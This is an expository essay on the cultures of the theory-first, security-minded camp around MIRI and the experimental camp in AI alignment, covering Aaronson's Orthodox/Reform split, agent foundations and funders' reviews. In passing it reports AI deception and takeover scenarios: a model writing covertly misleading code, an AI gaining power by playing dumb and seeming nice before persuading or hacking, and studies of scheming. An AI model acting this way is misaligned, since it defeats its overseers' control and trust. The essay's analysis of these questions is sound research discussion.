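# The cultural roots of the security-minded and experimental camps in AI alignment

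## The two camps and what is meant by their culture

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. It is part of AI safety, which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) defines as the broad effort to prevent and mitigate harm from AI through technical controls, organisational processes and governance standards.

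People who work on alignment disagree about how hard it is. Some expect the first attempt to align a system more capable than humans to fail and lead to human extinction. Others expect a familiar kind of hard engineering problem, in which methods break, people find out why, and the next version works better. Both groups read the same papers and use the same models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper on handing alignment research over to AI systems, cites an essay called *Alignment is not solved, but is increasingly looking solvable*.

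Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Aaronson watched the same language models arrive and drew very different conclusions from them. Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had spent decades urging everyone able to work on alignment to do so. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had kept his distance from the subject. In 2023 Aaronson told the podcaster Daniel Filan that the two had "literally switched positions". Yudkowsky was now writing that humanity was doomed, while Aaronson had taken a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI because the field was getting interesting. Each man had changed his estimate of the prospects, but Filan pointed out that Yudkowsky still wanted people to try, and Aaronson agreed.

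Aaronson's reason for moving partly explains the wider dispute. He argued that a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or data, because researchers need something outside themselves to show them when they are wrong. Quantum computing, his own field, had a theory for decades before it had experiments on an interesting scale. Deep learning has enormous amounts of data and almost no theory. Alignment, as he saw it, had neither until people could test systems such as GPT-3.

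Aaronson and Filan discussed whether tests on weak systems are informative about strong ones. Aaronson gave the example of a GPT model asked to write a sorting program that treated the number five differently from every other number, without making this obvious to a reader of the code. The model wrote a condition named "not five" that held when the number was five. Aaronson considered this deceit at the level of a preschooler, and he expected the ability to grow in stages that people could observe and work on. Filan raised the sceptic's objection that the frightening problems arise with systems clever enough to anticipate their overseers. Aaronson conceded that if AI jumped from harmless to secretly plotting in a single step, he would tend to agree with Yudkowsky that the problem sounded impossible, but he did not find such a jump plausible.

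A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. Capabilities research makes AI systems more able rather than better aligned. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer.

The security-rigour camp, centred on MIRI, holds that alignment needs the worst-case thinking of computer security, and a deep theory, before anyone builds powerful systems. The empirical-iteration camp, based in university machine-learning groups and the frontier labs, holds that researchers will do best by testing methods on real models, finding failures and fixing them as the models improve. Both descriptions are deliberately simplified, and many people straddle them. Aaronson places Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and then founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, somewhere between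 his own view and MIRI's on how far alignment research should answer to mainstream science. Alignment researchers also have a separate quarrel with the AI ethics community, which concentrates on present harms such as biased hiring software. Those sides overlap too. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) thanks contributors from "Ethics, Alignment, both, and neither".

### The organisations

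Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, in 2000. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on how the field organises itself, traces modern alignment research to his work. From about 2006 he reached a wider audience with a long series of essays, first on the blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong, a discussion forum that many alignment researchers still use. A few established academics brought the subject to a more conventional audience. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom did so from 2003, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for the subject at Berkeley in 2016.

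Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI was founded in 2015. Google introduced the transformer, the network design GPT is built on, in 2017, and OpenAI produced the first GPT model a year later. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

The labs developed in contact with MIRI's ideas. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former member of these circles and now a severe critic, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that Hassabis and Legg founded DeepMind because they already believed superintelligence would be the pivotal event in human history. Torres says much the same of OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a hostile account of the founders' motives, and Torres thinks profit played a part too. If it is even roughly right, the camps have common intellectual origins, and they differ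 less in whether they take advanced AI seriously than in how they think anyone could learn to control it.

### Epistemic cultures

In the sociology of science, this difference over what counts as learning something is a difference in epistemic culture. An epistemic culture is the set of shared habits by which a research community decides what makes a good question, good evidence and a result. In *Epistemic Cultures*, Knorr Cetina (1999) compared laboratories in high-energy physics and molecular biology and argued that researchers in the two fields come to know things in different ways. She focused on what she called the machineries of knowledge, meaning the instruments, methods and working arrangements that produce findings. Kruse and Silvast's *Alignment Work and Epistemic Cultures*, which uses "alignment" in a sense unrelated to AI, spells out the implication that different machinery would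 have produced different knowledge.

They also quote a list, from later work by Knorr Cetina and Werner Reichmann, of what keeps specialists apart: long training, division of labour, distinctive tools, particular funding sources, and the need to publish results. The list applies easily to AI. Someone trained to look for proofs will ask whether there is an argument that a safety method cannot fail, while someone trained in machine learning will ask how much it lowers the failure rate on a real model. An RLHF experiment that the second person counts as a result may therefore seem irrelevant to the first.

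Navaie tries to measure such habits. He argues that mainstream AI research rewards good average performance, so a 99.9% success rate may count as excellent, whereas in alignment the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe. In a pilot, he coded ten alignment papers for signs of stricter practice. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, nine discussed their remaining risks or limitations in some substance, and none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. With only ten papers and one coder, this is weak evidence (the 95% interval for the share citing such a check runs from zero to 28%). The sample came from RLHF, safety testing, interpretability and robustness, which are largely the empirical-iteration camp's subjects, so it cannot show whether MIRI's kind of work does any better.

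The best-known application of Knorr Cetina's idea to this field is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, published in the journal First Monday in 2024. They began in 2022. As Ahmed explains in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, a philosophy podcast, they started by looking at the FTX Future Fund, the grant-maker of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, to find out who did AI safety work. From there they examined four sites where the community recruits members and produces knowledge:

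- web forums and career advice
- AI forecasting
- AI safety research
- prize competitions

Their main claim is that three overlapping movements have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community": effective altruism (which tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort), longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future) and the study of existential risk. Building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student reads the forum, takes its career advice, joins a lab or non-profit, and writes research that the next student finds on the forum. Ahmed told Overthink that members came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics, and that they shared a small canon of books.

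The paper has a point of view. It appeared in a special issue on AI and power. The issue's editors told Hendrix that they had gathered critical work that was struggling to find a publisher, and that the contributors reviewed one another. Ahmed describes many of the community's fears as speculative. This doesn't undermine the paper's description of forums and prizes, but it is a reason for care with its judgements about whether the community's claims are sound.

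Ahmed and her colleagues describe a single community that includes people on both sides of the dispute over how difficult alignment is, so their account does not fit neatly onto the two camps. For example, Transformer reports that many safety researchers post on LessWrong rather than submit to conferences, but this habit is not confined to the security-rigour camp. Marius Hobbhahn, whose non-profit Apollo Research runs experiments on current models, also finds conferences too slow, and says that three months at the frontier are like three years elsewhere. The two camps largely share forums, funders and books, but they differ over evidence.

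The two camps do not have to stay separate. Kruse and Silvast note that epistemic cultures keep changing and that long collaboration can merge two of them into a new one. It can also leave both intact, with the two sides exchanging findings while each continues to work in its own way.

### Orthodox and Reform

Outsiders have often compared alignment to a religion. Aaronson replied in *Reform AI Alignment* in November 2022, about halfway through his year at OpenAI, that technological progress happens whether or not anyone believes in it. He then used the comparison to sort the field into an "Orthodox" branch, represented by Yudkowsky and MIRI, and a "Reform" branch, which included himself and a large fraction of the safety researchers in universities and industry. He listed eight differences between the branches. Some concern politics, such as the value of public outreach, and four concern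 method and difficulty.

The most important difference is about experiments. According to Aaronson, the Orthodox have little interest in safety research on existing systems, because they think the dangers of these systems are trivial compared with those of a future misaligned agent. Reform researchers regard such work as one of the only ways to get feedback from the world. He says the Orthodox fear a sudden takeover, in which an AI goes from innocuous to murderous within hours or days, while Reform fears a slow disaster that informed people see coming for decades and fail to prevent. In his account, the Orthodox also reject the norms of mainstream science as too slow, while Reform tries to bring mainstream science in. He adds that the Orthodox believe a superintelligence could work out how to seize whatever physical resources it needs, while Reform expects it to need a stable power supply,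 robust links to the physical world and probably human allies.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for forecasting AI, answered all eight points in the comments. He accepted the first four as lopsided but basically right and called the last four unfair. On speed, he said that even Yudkowsky had often mentioned periods such as six months, and that he had been saying a few months to a few years. He said the Orthodox would love mainstream science to join in but doubt it can change fast enough. He agreed that an AI needs electricity and some way to act on the world, but argued that a clever one could get both fairly easily by playing dumb, seeming nice, and then using persuasion or hacking.

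Aaronson thanked Kokotajlo and called his amendments quibbles. That seems too dismissive, because a two-year transition is a different forecast from a two-day one and leaves much more time to correct mistakes. Aaronson partly conceded this when he proposed counting a transition as sudden if it takes less than a year, not sudden if it takes more than a decade, and indeterminate if it falls in between. Part of Kokotajlo's range falls in that indeterminate period.

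Of these four differences, Kokotajlo accepted only the one over experiments as described. He and Aaronson agree that people have a terrible record of solving problems without feedback from reality. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is such a problem, and says this is why the Orthodox are so pessimistic. He asked how studying the failures of the image generator DALL-E would show which methods will work on an AI that may be deceiving its makers. Aaronson answered with two results that had surprised him. A little reinforcement learning on top of a basic language model went a long way towards suppressing misbehaviour, and researchers could train a model to lie and then find something like its true beliefs inside it. Those are real findings about the models of 2022, but the camps still disagree about whether they carry over to a system that is trying to defeat the methods used on it.

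Other readers disliked the labels. One wrote that the eight views split up the real clusters of opinion, since many people doubt that humanity is doomed but are still wary of public advocacy. Another scored himself as Reform on five points, Orthodox on two and neither on one. Some thought the terms would entrench the division they described. "Reform" implies that the older version is defective, and Aaronson wrote throughout as one of "we Reform AI-riskers". The objection is strong, but the split does not depend on Aaronson's terms. In 2025 the blog Astral Codex Ten drew a similar line between MIRI and people it called "incrementalists".

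### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

According to Astral Codex Ten, each side sincerely believes its position and also thinks it is the more effective public message. The incrementalists think moderation preserves their relationships with academia, industry and government. MIRI thinks the public is tired of hedged statements and might respond to a blunt one.

A belief can be true even when a coincidence like this makes its source look suspect. One person may think AI will kill everyone because he grew up on LessWrong, and another may think the problem is manageable because a lab pays her, but neither explanation would show that the belief is false. Philosophers call the mistake of judging a claim by its source the genetic fallacy. People get true beliefs as well as false ones from teachers, friends and employers.

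The origins of a belief do matter, but only for judging how much weight to give the fact that people hold it. If a person would have come to hold a belief whether or not it was true, his holding it is poor evidence for it, and a thousand colleagues who acquired it the same way add little. Transformer quotes researchers who make a similar point about studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. They warn that the people who run these studies mostly belong to one tight-knit community and may over-interpret what they see. That is a reason to have outsiders repeat the experiments, though they may find the same thing. The same applies to a lab's reassuring results about its own models.

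## MIRI's mathematics and the case for theory first

MIRI began in 2000 with a plan to build artificial intelligence soon. Yudkowsky believed at the time that a sufficiently intelligent machine would have good values by default. He gave up that belief within a few years but still meant to build AI. His new aim was a "Friendly AI" that could keep improving its own design while holding on to humane values.

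Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI itself, or a functional equivalent, creating Friendly AI. Muehlhauser was less confident that MIRI should try. When they rewrote the organisation's mission statement in early 2013, they compromised on several purposes: research, raising awareness, advising people and, "as necessary", implementing a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane and stable goals. In the LessWrong discussion *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a reply on MIRI's behalf defined success as building a Friendly AI.

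People who were there still disagree about how seriously MIRI held this plan and for how long. Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer, had argued against the plan since 2004. He raised the question again in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) and in a 2026 exchange with Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before taking up agent foundations (mathematical research on idealised agents). Dai believes that MIRI still intended to build friendly AI itself in 2016. He noted that MIRI had stated the plan around 2013, and said he could find no clear retraction until much later. He also recalled that Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, had told him MIRI was recruiting people for a serious push towards human-level AI.

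The evidence for 2013 is good because it includes MIRI's own mission statement, but the evidence for 2016 is mostly one person's memory of what another told him. A commenter who had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade remembered a different plan, which was to make technical progress, build a public research field, and improve the judgement of the people who would make the big decisions. Yudkowsky said in October 2013 that the safe project did not have to be in MIRI's basement.

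Dai thinks the plan was bad even if alignment had turned out to be technically easy, because a small team working fast and in secret could not have found every hidden flaw in its design. So only a reckless team would have switched the machine on. He compares the case to cryptography, where experts have published proofs that a protocol is secure, the whole field has checked them, and years later someone has broken the protocol because the proof made a wrong assumption about what an attacker could do.

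Dai's *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* quotes an earlier defence by Carl Shulman, a researcher at MIRI, who argued that the point of keeping the team small was that it could stop and abandon a design that nobody could show to be safe. Ngo argued similarly in 2026 that, because the first step of the plan was to solve the theory, a team that failed would have failed harmlessly, leaving some unfinished mathematics and no machine. That is a fair description of what happened, but it does not answer Dai's worry about a team that wrongly believes it has succeeded.

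### The turn to mathematics

Until 2013 MIRI spent much of its effort on an annual conference, training people to reason better, and papers explaining why AI might be dangerous. MIRI (2013) then announced that it had handed the conference and the training to other organisations and would do less public outreach and put mathematics first. Muehlhauser told supporters in *Greetings from The Executive Director* that this had been the goal for roughly a decade.

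MIRI divided the open questions about Friendly AI into philosophy problems, which nobody could yet state clearly, and mathematics problems, which a mathematician could start on immediately. One philosophy problem was how to work out what people really value. MIRI hoped to turn philosophy problems into mathematics problems over time, as Claude Shannon had done for information and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had done for rational choice.

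MIRI started with the mathematics partly because of the people it could attract. Good philosophical work was hard to buy, but a mathematician could quickly understand a clearly stated problem and might work on it without sharing any of MIRI's beliefs about AI. Within hours of MIRI posting a draft of one result, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers had commented on it. Muehlhauser also hoped that technical work would draw in exceptionally able people, who might then think about strategy too. MIRI therefore chose its problems partly for their appeal to mathematicians, and it filled up with people who saw proofs as the natural form for results.

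The draft came out of a four-person workshop in November 2012. Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. The participants found what MIRI called a loophole: a system that assigns probabilities to sentences can describe its own probabilities almost exactly. The result matters for Friendly AI because a machine that redesigns itself has to reason about its own reasoning. Christiano developed the result further, and later became a leading figure in a much more experimental kind of alignment research.

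Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser as director, set out MIRI's approach in 2015. He looked for problems that researchers would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". He then kept those that people could start work on immediately, that ordinary AI research would probably not solve, and that nobody could safely leave to a machine.

His main example is a computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Researchers already knew, in principle, how to make such a computer maximise a score. It would treat every possible program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about what is producing its observations. It would discard the programs that conflict with what it has seen, give more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and take the actions they predict will score highest. If the computer could reach the device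 that issues the score, its best plan would probably be to break in and set the score to maximum, but the method works if the device is indestructible.

Diamond is a harder goal, because the program receives no score for how much diamond exists. It has to use its own model of the world to estimate how many carbon atoms have bonded as diamond. It also has to still recognize diamond after it learns that atoms consist of smaller particles and rebuilds its model. Soares said that nobody knew how to write this program, even with unlimited computing power. He thought that people who could not solve a problem even then were probably missing a basic concept, and that they were not ready to write a practical version.

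His precedent was chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play it. In 1950 Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching every line of play. No real computer could run that search, and it was more than four decades before a machine beat the world champion, but Shannon had shown what practical programs needed to approximate.

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, turned this approach into a research agenda. Its section on reliable agents had four parts:

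- how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself
- how it should make decisions
- how it should assign probabilities to mathematical claims that it has not yet proved or disproved
- how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself

### Two programs and Löb's theorem

A result about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma illustrates what MIRI's researchers counted as progress. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

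Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code. Each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and defects otherwise. At first sight the two seem stuck, because what each program does depends on what it can prove about the other. It looks just as consistent for both to find no proof and defect as for both to find a proof and cooperate.

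Martin Löb proved in 1955 a theorem that settles the matter. Write □P for "there is a proof of P" in some standard system of arithmetic. Löb's theorem is that if the system can prove "if □P, then P", it can prove P itself. The derivation for the two programs takes four steps:

1. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. Suppose there is a proof of P. Then there is a proof that the second program cooperates, so the first program finds it and cooperates. By the same reasoning the second program cooperates too. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true.
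3. Step 2 uses only the text of the two programs and elementary facts about proofs, so the system can carry it out for itself. It can therefore prove "if □P, then P".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. That proof exists, each program finds it, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, though it seems to permit circular reasoning. Gödel proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose a system proves "if □P, then P", and we add the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system can prove that the original has no proof of P, which amounts to proving that the enlarged system is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must then be inconsistent. So assuming that P is false leads to a contradiction, and the original system proves P.

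The programs are also hard to exploit. If an opponent always defects, there is no proof that it cooperates (as long as arithmetic is consistent), so the program defects. Two programs by different authors, with no shared history and no way of punishing each other, can cooperate because each can prove that the other will.

The idealisations are severe. Each program has an exact copy of the other's code, unlimited time to search through proofs, and only two possible actions. The mathematician Andrew Critch later proved a version for programs with limited computing time. But a large neural network doesn't follow a short rule that anyone can read off, and nobody knows how to prove much about what one will do. The cooperation paper cites one early contributor for its main result. He called agent foundations an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, but wrote in 2026 that he saw little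 connection between it and the alignment of the AI systems that companies now build.

The same theorem causes a problem elsewhere in MIRI's agenda. Before an AI that acts only on what it can prove replaces itself with an improved version, it would need to prove that whatever its successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same system of proof, this means proving "if □P, then P" for every statement P. By Löb's theorem, the AI can do that only for statements it can already prove, so it cannot trust in general a successor whose system is as strong as its own. It can trust a successor with a weaker system, but that successor can trust only one with a still weaker system, and so on. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle, and a machine that rewrites itself many times would need some way around it.

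### Why theory first

In 2018 MIRI published a dialogue by Yudkowsky, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, to explain why it worked on problems so far from any real AI. The dialogue is set in a world where people have aircraft but never discovered Newton's physics. Beth works at a mathematics institute that wants to send a rocket to the Moon. Alfonso, a sceptic, would point the craft at the Moon and let the pilot steer.

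Beth is studying how to fire an imaginary cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will reach the Moon with a cannon. Beth agrees, but says that anyone who knew how to reach the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. She chose cannons because people already have good mathematics for them, so two researchers who disagree can work out which of them is wrong. If she asks someone with a complicated rocket design why the rocket won't miss, they just assert that it won't.

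Alfonso also accuses her of wanting mathematical certainty about a messy world. Beth answers that she thinks the chance of success is about zero and wants to get it above zero, not raise it from 99% to 100%. A proof about a rocket in a vacuum would not guarantee a landing, but steering might work once the rocket was roughly on course.

The dialogue makes MIRI's pessimism much easier to understand. Someone who has spent years on the diamond problem or the Löbian obstacle has seen plausible ideas fail even with unlimited computing power, a simple goal and no one trying to deceive anyone. Real systems have limited computing power and complicated goals, and there is a great deal about them that nobody understands. If the easy version is unsolved, it seems natural to conclude that a solution to the real one is much further off. A machine-learning researcher who has watched method after method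 work better than theory predicted will have the opposite instinct.

The inference assumes that the idealised problem is easier than the real one, which is true only if the idealisation removes difficulties and keeps the helpful features. The diamond computer starts with no knowledge of human concepts and has to identify diamond in a model it built itself. A language model acquires a usable concept of diamond from human writing, without anyone solving Soares's problem. The diamond example still gives reason to doubt that a powerful system would pursue that concept faithfully. But people needed less theory than the example suggested before a machine could understand what they meant.

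Some readers complained that the dialogue unfairly favors MIRI's side, since everyone knows that rockets need orbital mechanics. A defender answered that Yudkowsky wrote it to make MIRI's view clear, not to argue that AI is like rocketry in the relevant way. That seems right, so the case for theory has to rest on other arguments.

Ngo offers a better argument for putting theory first. Alignment researchers want to influence systems far more capable than any they can test, so they need knowledge that still holds far outside the conditions in which they gained it. Good scientific theories have provided such knowledge, and Ngo doubts that engineering alone can. When a critic replied that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics, Ngo asked whether the critic would have said the same about motion before Newton, living things before Darwin, or mathematical thought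 before Turing. The best theories are so much simpler than what they explain that almost nobody can imagine them in advance, so a field that seems messy only because nobody understands it looks just like one that really is messy.

This is a good reason not to rule out a theory of intelligence, but a weaker reason to expect one, because Ngo's list consists of successes and he accepts that some fields have stayed messy. It also leaves open how long the theory would take, and alignment researchers, unlike Newton, may have a deadline. Ngo acknowledges that he has a stake in the answer, although he dismissed agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety and only later changed his mind.

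### The critics who held the money

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote a critique of MIRI in 2012. He argued that a machine built to maximise a "Friendly" goal would be extremely dangerous even if its design was based on a theory, because a single mistake in an untested theory could be fatal. He also thought MIRI had neglected a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out a route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to follow it. Yudkowsky replied that a machine able to find brilliant plans for people to carry out would have many of the same dangers, since people could not check the plans well enough.

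Karnofsky's first objection, which resembles Dai's, is still strong. His second is weaker now because companies have turned language models that answered questions into agents. Karnofsky later said that the most important evidence for him had been MIRI's lack of impressive endorsements from relevant experts.

Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in October 2013, along with Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later moved into machine learning and co-founded Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published the transcript, which records the two camps arguing. Steinhardt doubted both that mathematicians had the best skills for the work and that safety had to be part of a system's design from the start. Amodei asked whether a vision system that had learned from data, and that nobody fully understood, would already be unsafe as part of a Friendly AI.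 Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about that, but he worried about the parts of a machine that make decisions, and above all about any part that could rewrite the machine.

Steinhardt and Yudkowsky disagreed most clearly about testing. Steinhardt thought Yudkowsky didn't trust statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky said he trusted them to hold exactly as stated. If he had drawn a thousand balls from a barrel without a failure, he would bet on the next ball from the same barrel. But he thought a superintelligence acting in the real world would face conditions unlike those of its past tests, and each time it rewrote itself it could introduce a permanent error. Steinhardt thought this overstated the difference between testing and use. He said the brain is robust because no single part makes its decisions alone. An AI that blindly trusted whatever had worked in the past, he argued, would fail at ordinary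 tasks before it became dangerous.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Karnofsky then led, reviewed MIRI's recent papers, consulting outside academics and its own technical advisers, who around this time included Amodei and Christiano. It concluded that the work was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and that the research agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other work Open Philanthropy could support. It still gave MIRI $500,000, partly to compensate MIRI for the time it had spent on the review.

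Academics can judge fairly well how difficult a theorem is, but they are less able to judge whether it will matter for machines that do not exist yet, which was the question that divided the camps. MIRI's later work on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, was better received. An outside machine-learning researcher praised it highly, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $3.75 million.

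Daniel Dewey, who managed AI grants at Open Philanthropy, published an assessment that year. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for MIRI's research that was both persuasive and faithful to MIRI's views, but had failed. He instead gave a simpler argument that nobody can satisfactorily explain how an AI system should reason and make decisions, and that with something this important it would be good to know what we are doing. He put the chance that other approaches were more promising at around 75%, thinking especially of training AI systems to reason as people do, which Christiano favoured. He also noted that few AI researchers supported MIRI's programme, and concluded that MIRI was about the right size.

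Dai replied that Christiano's approach might look better only because it was younger. He estimated that people had discussed MIRI's ideas online at least ten times as much, which had given critics far more chance to find flaws. Ngo later objected to Dewey's use of AI researchers' opinions because most of them did not yet take the prospect of human-level AI seriously. Both replies weaken Dewey's comparison, but they don't supply the detailed case for MIRI's research that Dewey had been unable to write, and a funder could reasonably have given its absence a lot of weight.

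### From secrecy to advocacy

In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep the results of its newer research private by default. It feared that real insight into how minds work would also help people build more powerful AI, and it wanted its researchers to be able to think without justifying every step to outsiders. The policy lasted four or five years.

By then, Yudkowsky and his colleagues had also changed their goal. Around 2014 to 2016, they moved from a Friendly AI that would look after the whole future to a more limited machine that would carry out one task big enough to end the danger from other AI projects. People could then take their time over the rest. MIRI's researchers called such a task a pivotal act, and one example they discussed was melting all the world's advanced computer chips.

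Because MIRI kept its research secret, outsiders could not assess it, be persuaded by its results or correct its mistakes. This was odd for people who had turned to mathematics partly because it let researchers show one another to be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares eventually judged that their efforts had failed, and they knew of no new direction promising enough to make it MIRI's focus. The failure is some evidence that alignment is hard, but it could also have happened because MIRI picked the wrong approach. The secrecy makes it difficult for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

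MIRI then turned to the public and to governments. Readers discussing its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* debated how to weigh international cooperation to halt AI progress against other ways of buying time. One asked how confident MIRI was that an organisation built for basic research could influence policy. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares presented MIRI's argument to a general audience in a book.

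### Who does the theory now

In June 2026 Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett tried to list the people working directly on how to align a superintelligence. In *PSA*, a post they called very quick, they named the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, a new organisation called Sequent and scattered individuals. They classed most other AI safety work as indirect, including measuring what models can do, limiting the damage a misaligned model could cause, and policy. They said they did not work on alignment themselves, and later called their original title unnecessarily provocative.

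One commenter estimated that a few hundred people were doing direct alignment work. He or she counted people who make current models more honest, study how training generalises, or work out how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, and thought many of these techniques would still matter for more powerful systems. Another commenter asked why the list included an ambitious project at the Alignment Research Center to understand the insides of neural networks, but left out everyone building on existing methods for doing so.

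The size of the field depends on what alignment methods have to achieve. Very few people are working on methods that would work for AI of any level of ability. Many more count if the methods need only work for the first superintelligent systems, which could then help to align their successors. The two sides disagree about what the field's central problem is, so Nguyen and Barnett's figure is poor evidence that the field has neglected it.

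Commenters also revisited the old argument over whether theory can succeed without experiments. One wrote that companies had reached human-level AI through computing power, data and trial and error, without understanding intelligence, and that alignment would progress the same way. Another cited general relativity, which Einstein worked out largely from principle and physicists were still confirming a century later. The trial-and-error side called relativity a famous exception. A third commenter accepted that theory without experiments has a poor record, but argued that the decisive experiment would mean building a superintelligence, which might kill everyone. On that view, theory is the better choice even if it will probably fail.

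Sequent is now called Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, one of the founders, explained in *Geoffrey Irving’s Shortform* that they changed the name two weeks after the launch because a software-verification company was already using the first one. Irving had been chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute and had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind. His co-founders include Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to study how neural networks learn. Their launch post, *Resolution (fka Sequent)* (2026), described a non-profit that would grow to 40 to 80 people in two years and pursue several kinds of theory at once.

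Before anyone trains a superintelligence, Resolution's founders want reasons to believe that good behaviour in tests will carry over to situations nobody can control. They think the labs' experimental programmes are unlikely to provide such reasons. Among other things, they aim to guarantee that a given training method, with enough training and data, reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level. They hope to prove this under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. They do not expect to prove it for neural networks as they are.

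This is very different from MIRI's 2013 programme. Resolution's founders want experiments to check the theory at every stage, and they accept that a proof about a simplified system can never give full confidence. They also plan to have AI systems do much of the research, because they think "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" for telling real progress from apparent progress. They initially hoped to raise between $100 million and $150 million. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that they received $160 million. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given MIRI $500,000 ten years earlier.

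Resolution also has a team that continues MIRI's line of work. Its members are Jeremy Gillen, Kaarel Hänni and the former MIRI researchers Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen listed projects on how minds form concepts, when one agent should trust another, and better foundations for game theory. He still thinks people need a new understanding of minds before they can safely build a superintelligence. But he expects his team's research, like most work on AI safety, to be of little use if superintelligence comes soon, and he considers delaying superintelligence a higher priority.

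## The security analogy and the case for worst-case thinking

MIRI took its research problems from mathematics and used a standard from computer security to judge whether a design is safe. Almost every proposal for aligning a powerful AI looks unsafe by that standard.

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer, popularised the term "security mindset" for the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail, whereas engineers usually ask how to make it work. Yudkowsky quotes Schneier's examples in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. One is a toy ant farm sold without ants. The buyer wrote an address on a card, and the company posted the ants there. A friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anybody he named. Another example is SmartWater, a liquid that people paint on their valuables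 to prove ownership. Schneier thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and calling the police.

MIRI added a second habit of trusting a design only when there is a clear argument that it is safe. This habit came partly from a different group, who prove properties of software.

### The specialists MIRI interviewed

In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption system could also factor a very large number, which nobody knew how to do quickly. Cryptographers call such systems provably secure. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) starts from this result. In it, Muehlhauser argues, as Dai does about cryptography, that such a proof gives more confidence but not certainty.

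MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) counts 54 expert interviews that year, on many subjects. Several were with specialists in high-assurance software, which must work reliably in settings such as aircraft and spacecraft. They include MIRI's *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems* (2014), with a NASA researcher, and *Robert Constable on correct-by-construction programming* (2014), with a Cornell computer scientist who works on the connection between programs and mathematical proofs.

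In MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, Muehlhauser said AI scientists seemed to belong to two cultures. Some build a working system by ordinary methods and try to make it safe near the end, while others think strong guarantees are usually possible only if the designers plan for safety from the start. Most of the machine-learning researchers he spoke to seemed to belong to the first culture. Vassev, a software engineer who had worked with NASA, leaned towards the second but thought each approach had its place, depending on how much safety mattered for the system.

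Kathleen Fisher, who ran a programme on secure vehicles and other machines at DARPA, the American military research agency, told MIRI why it is so hard to verify a program after it has been written. A correct program relies on certain facts staying true while it runs, and often only the programmer knows what they are, so anyone verifying the finished code has to rediscover them. A programmer who expects to prove a program correct will also choose the version that is easiest to prove.

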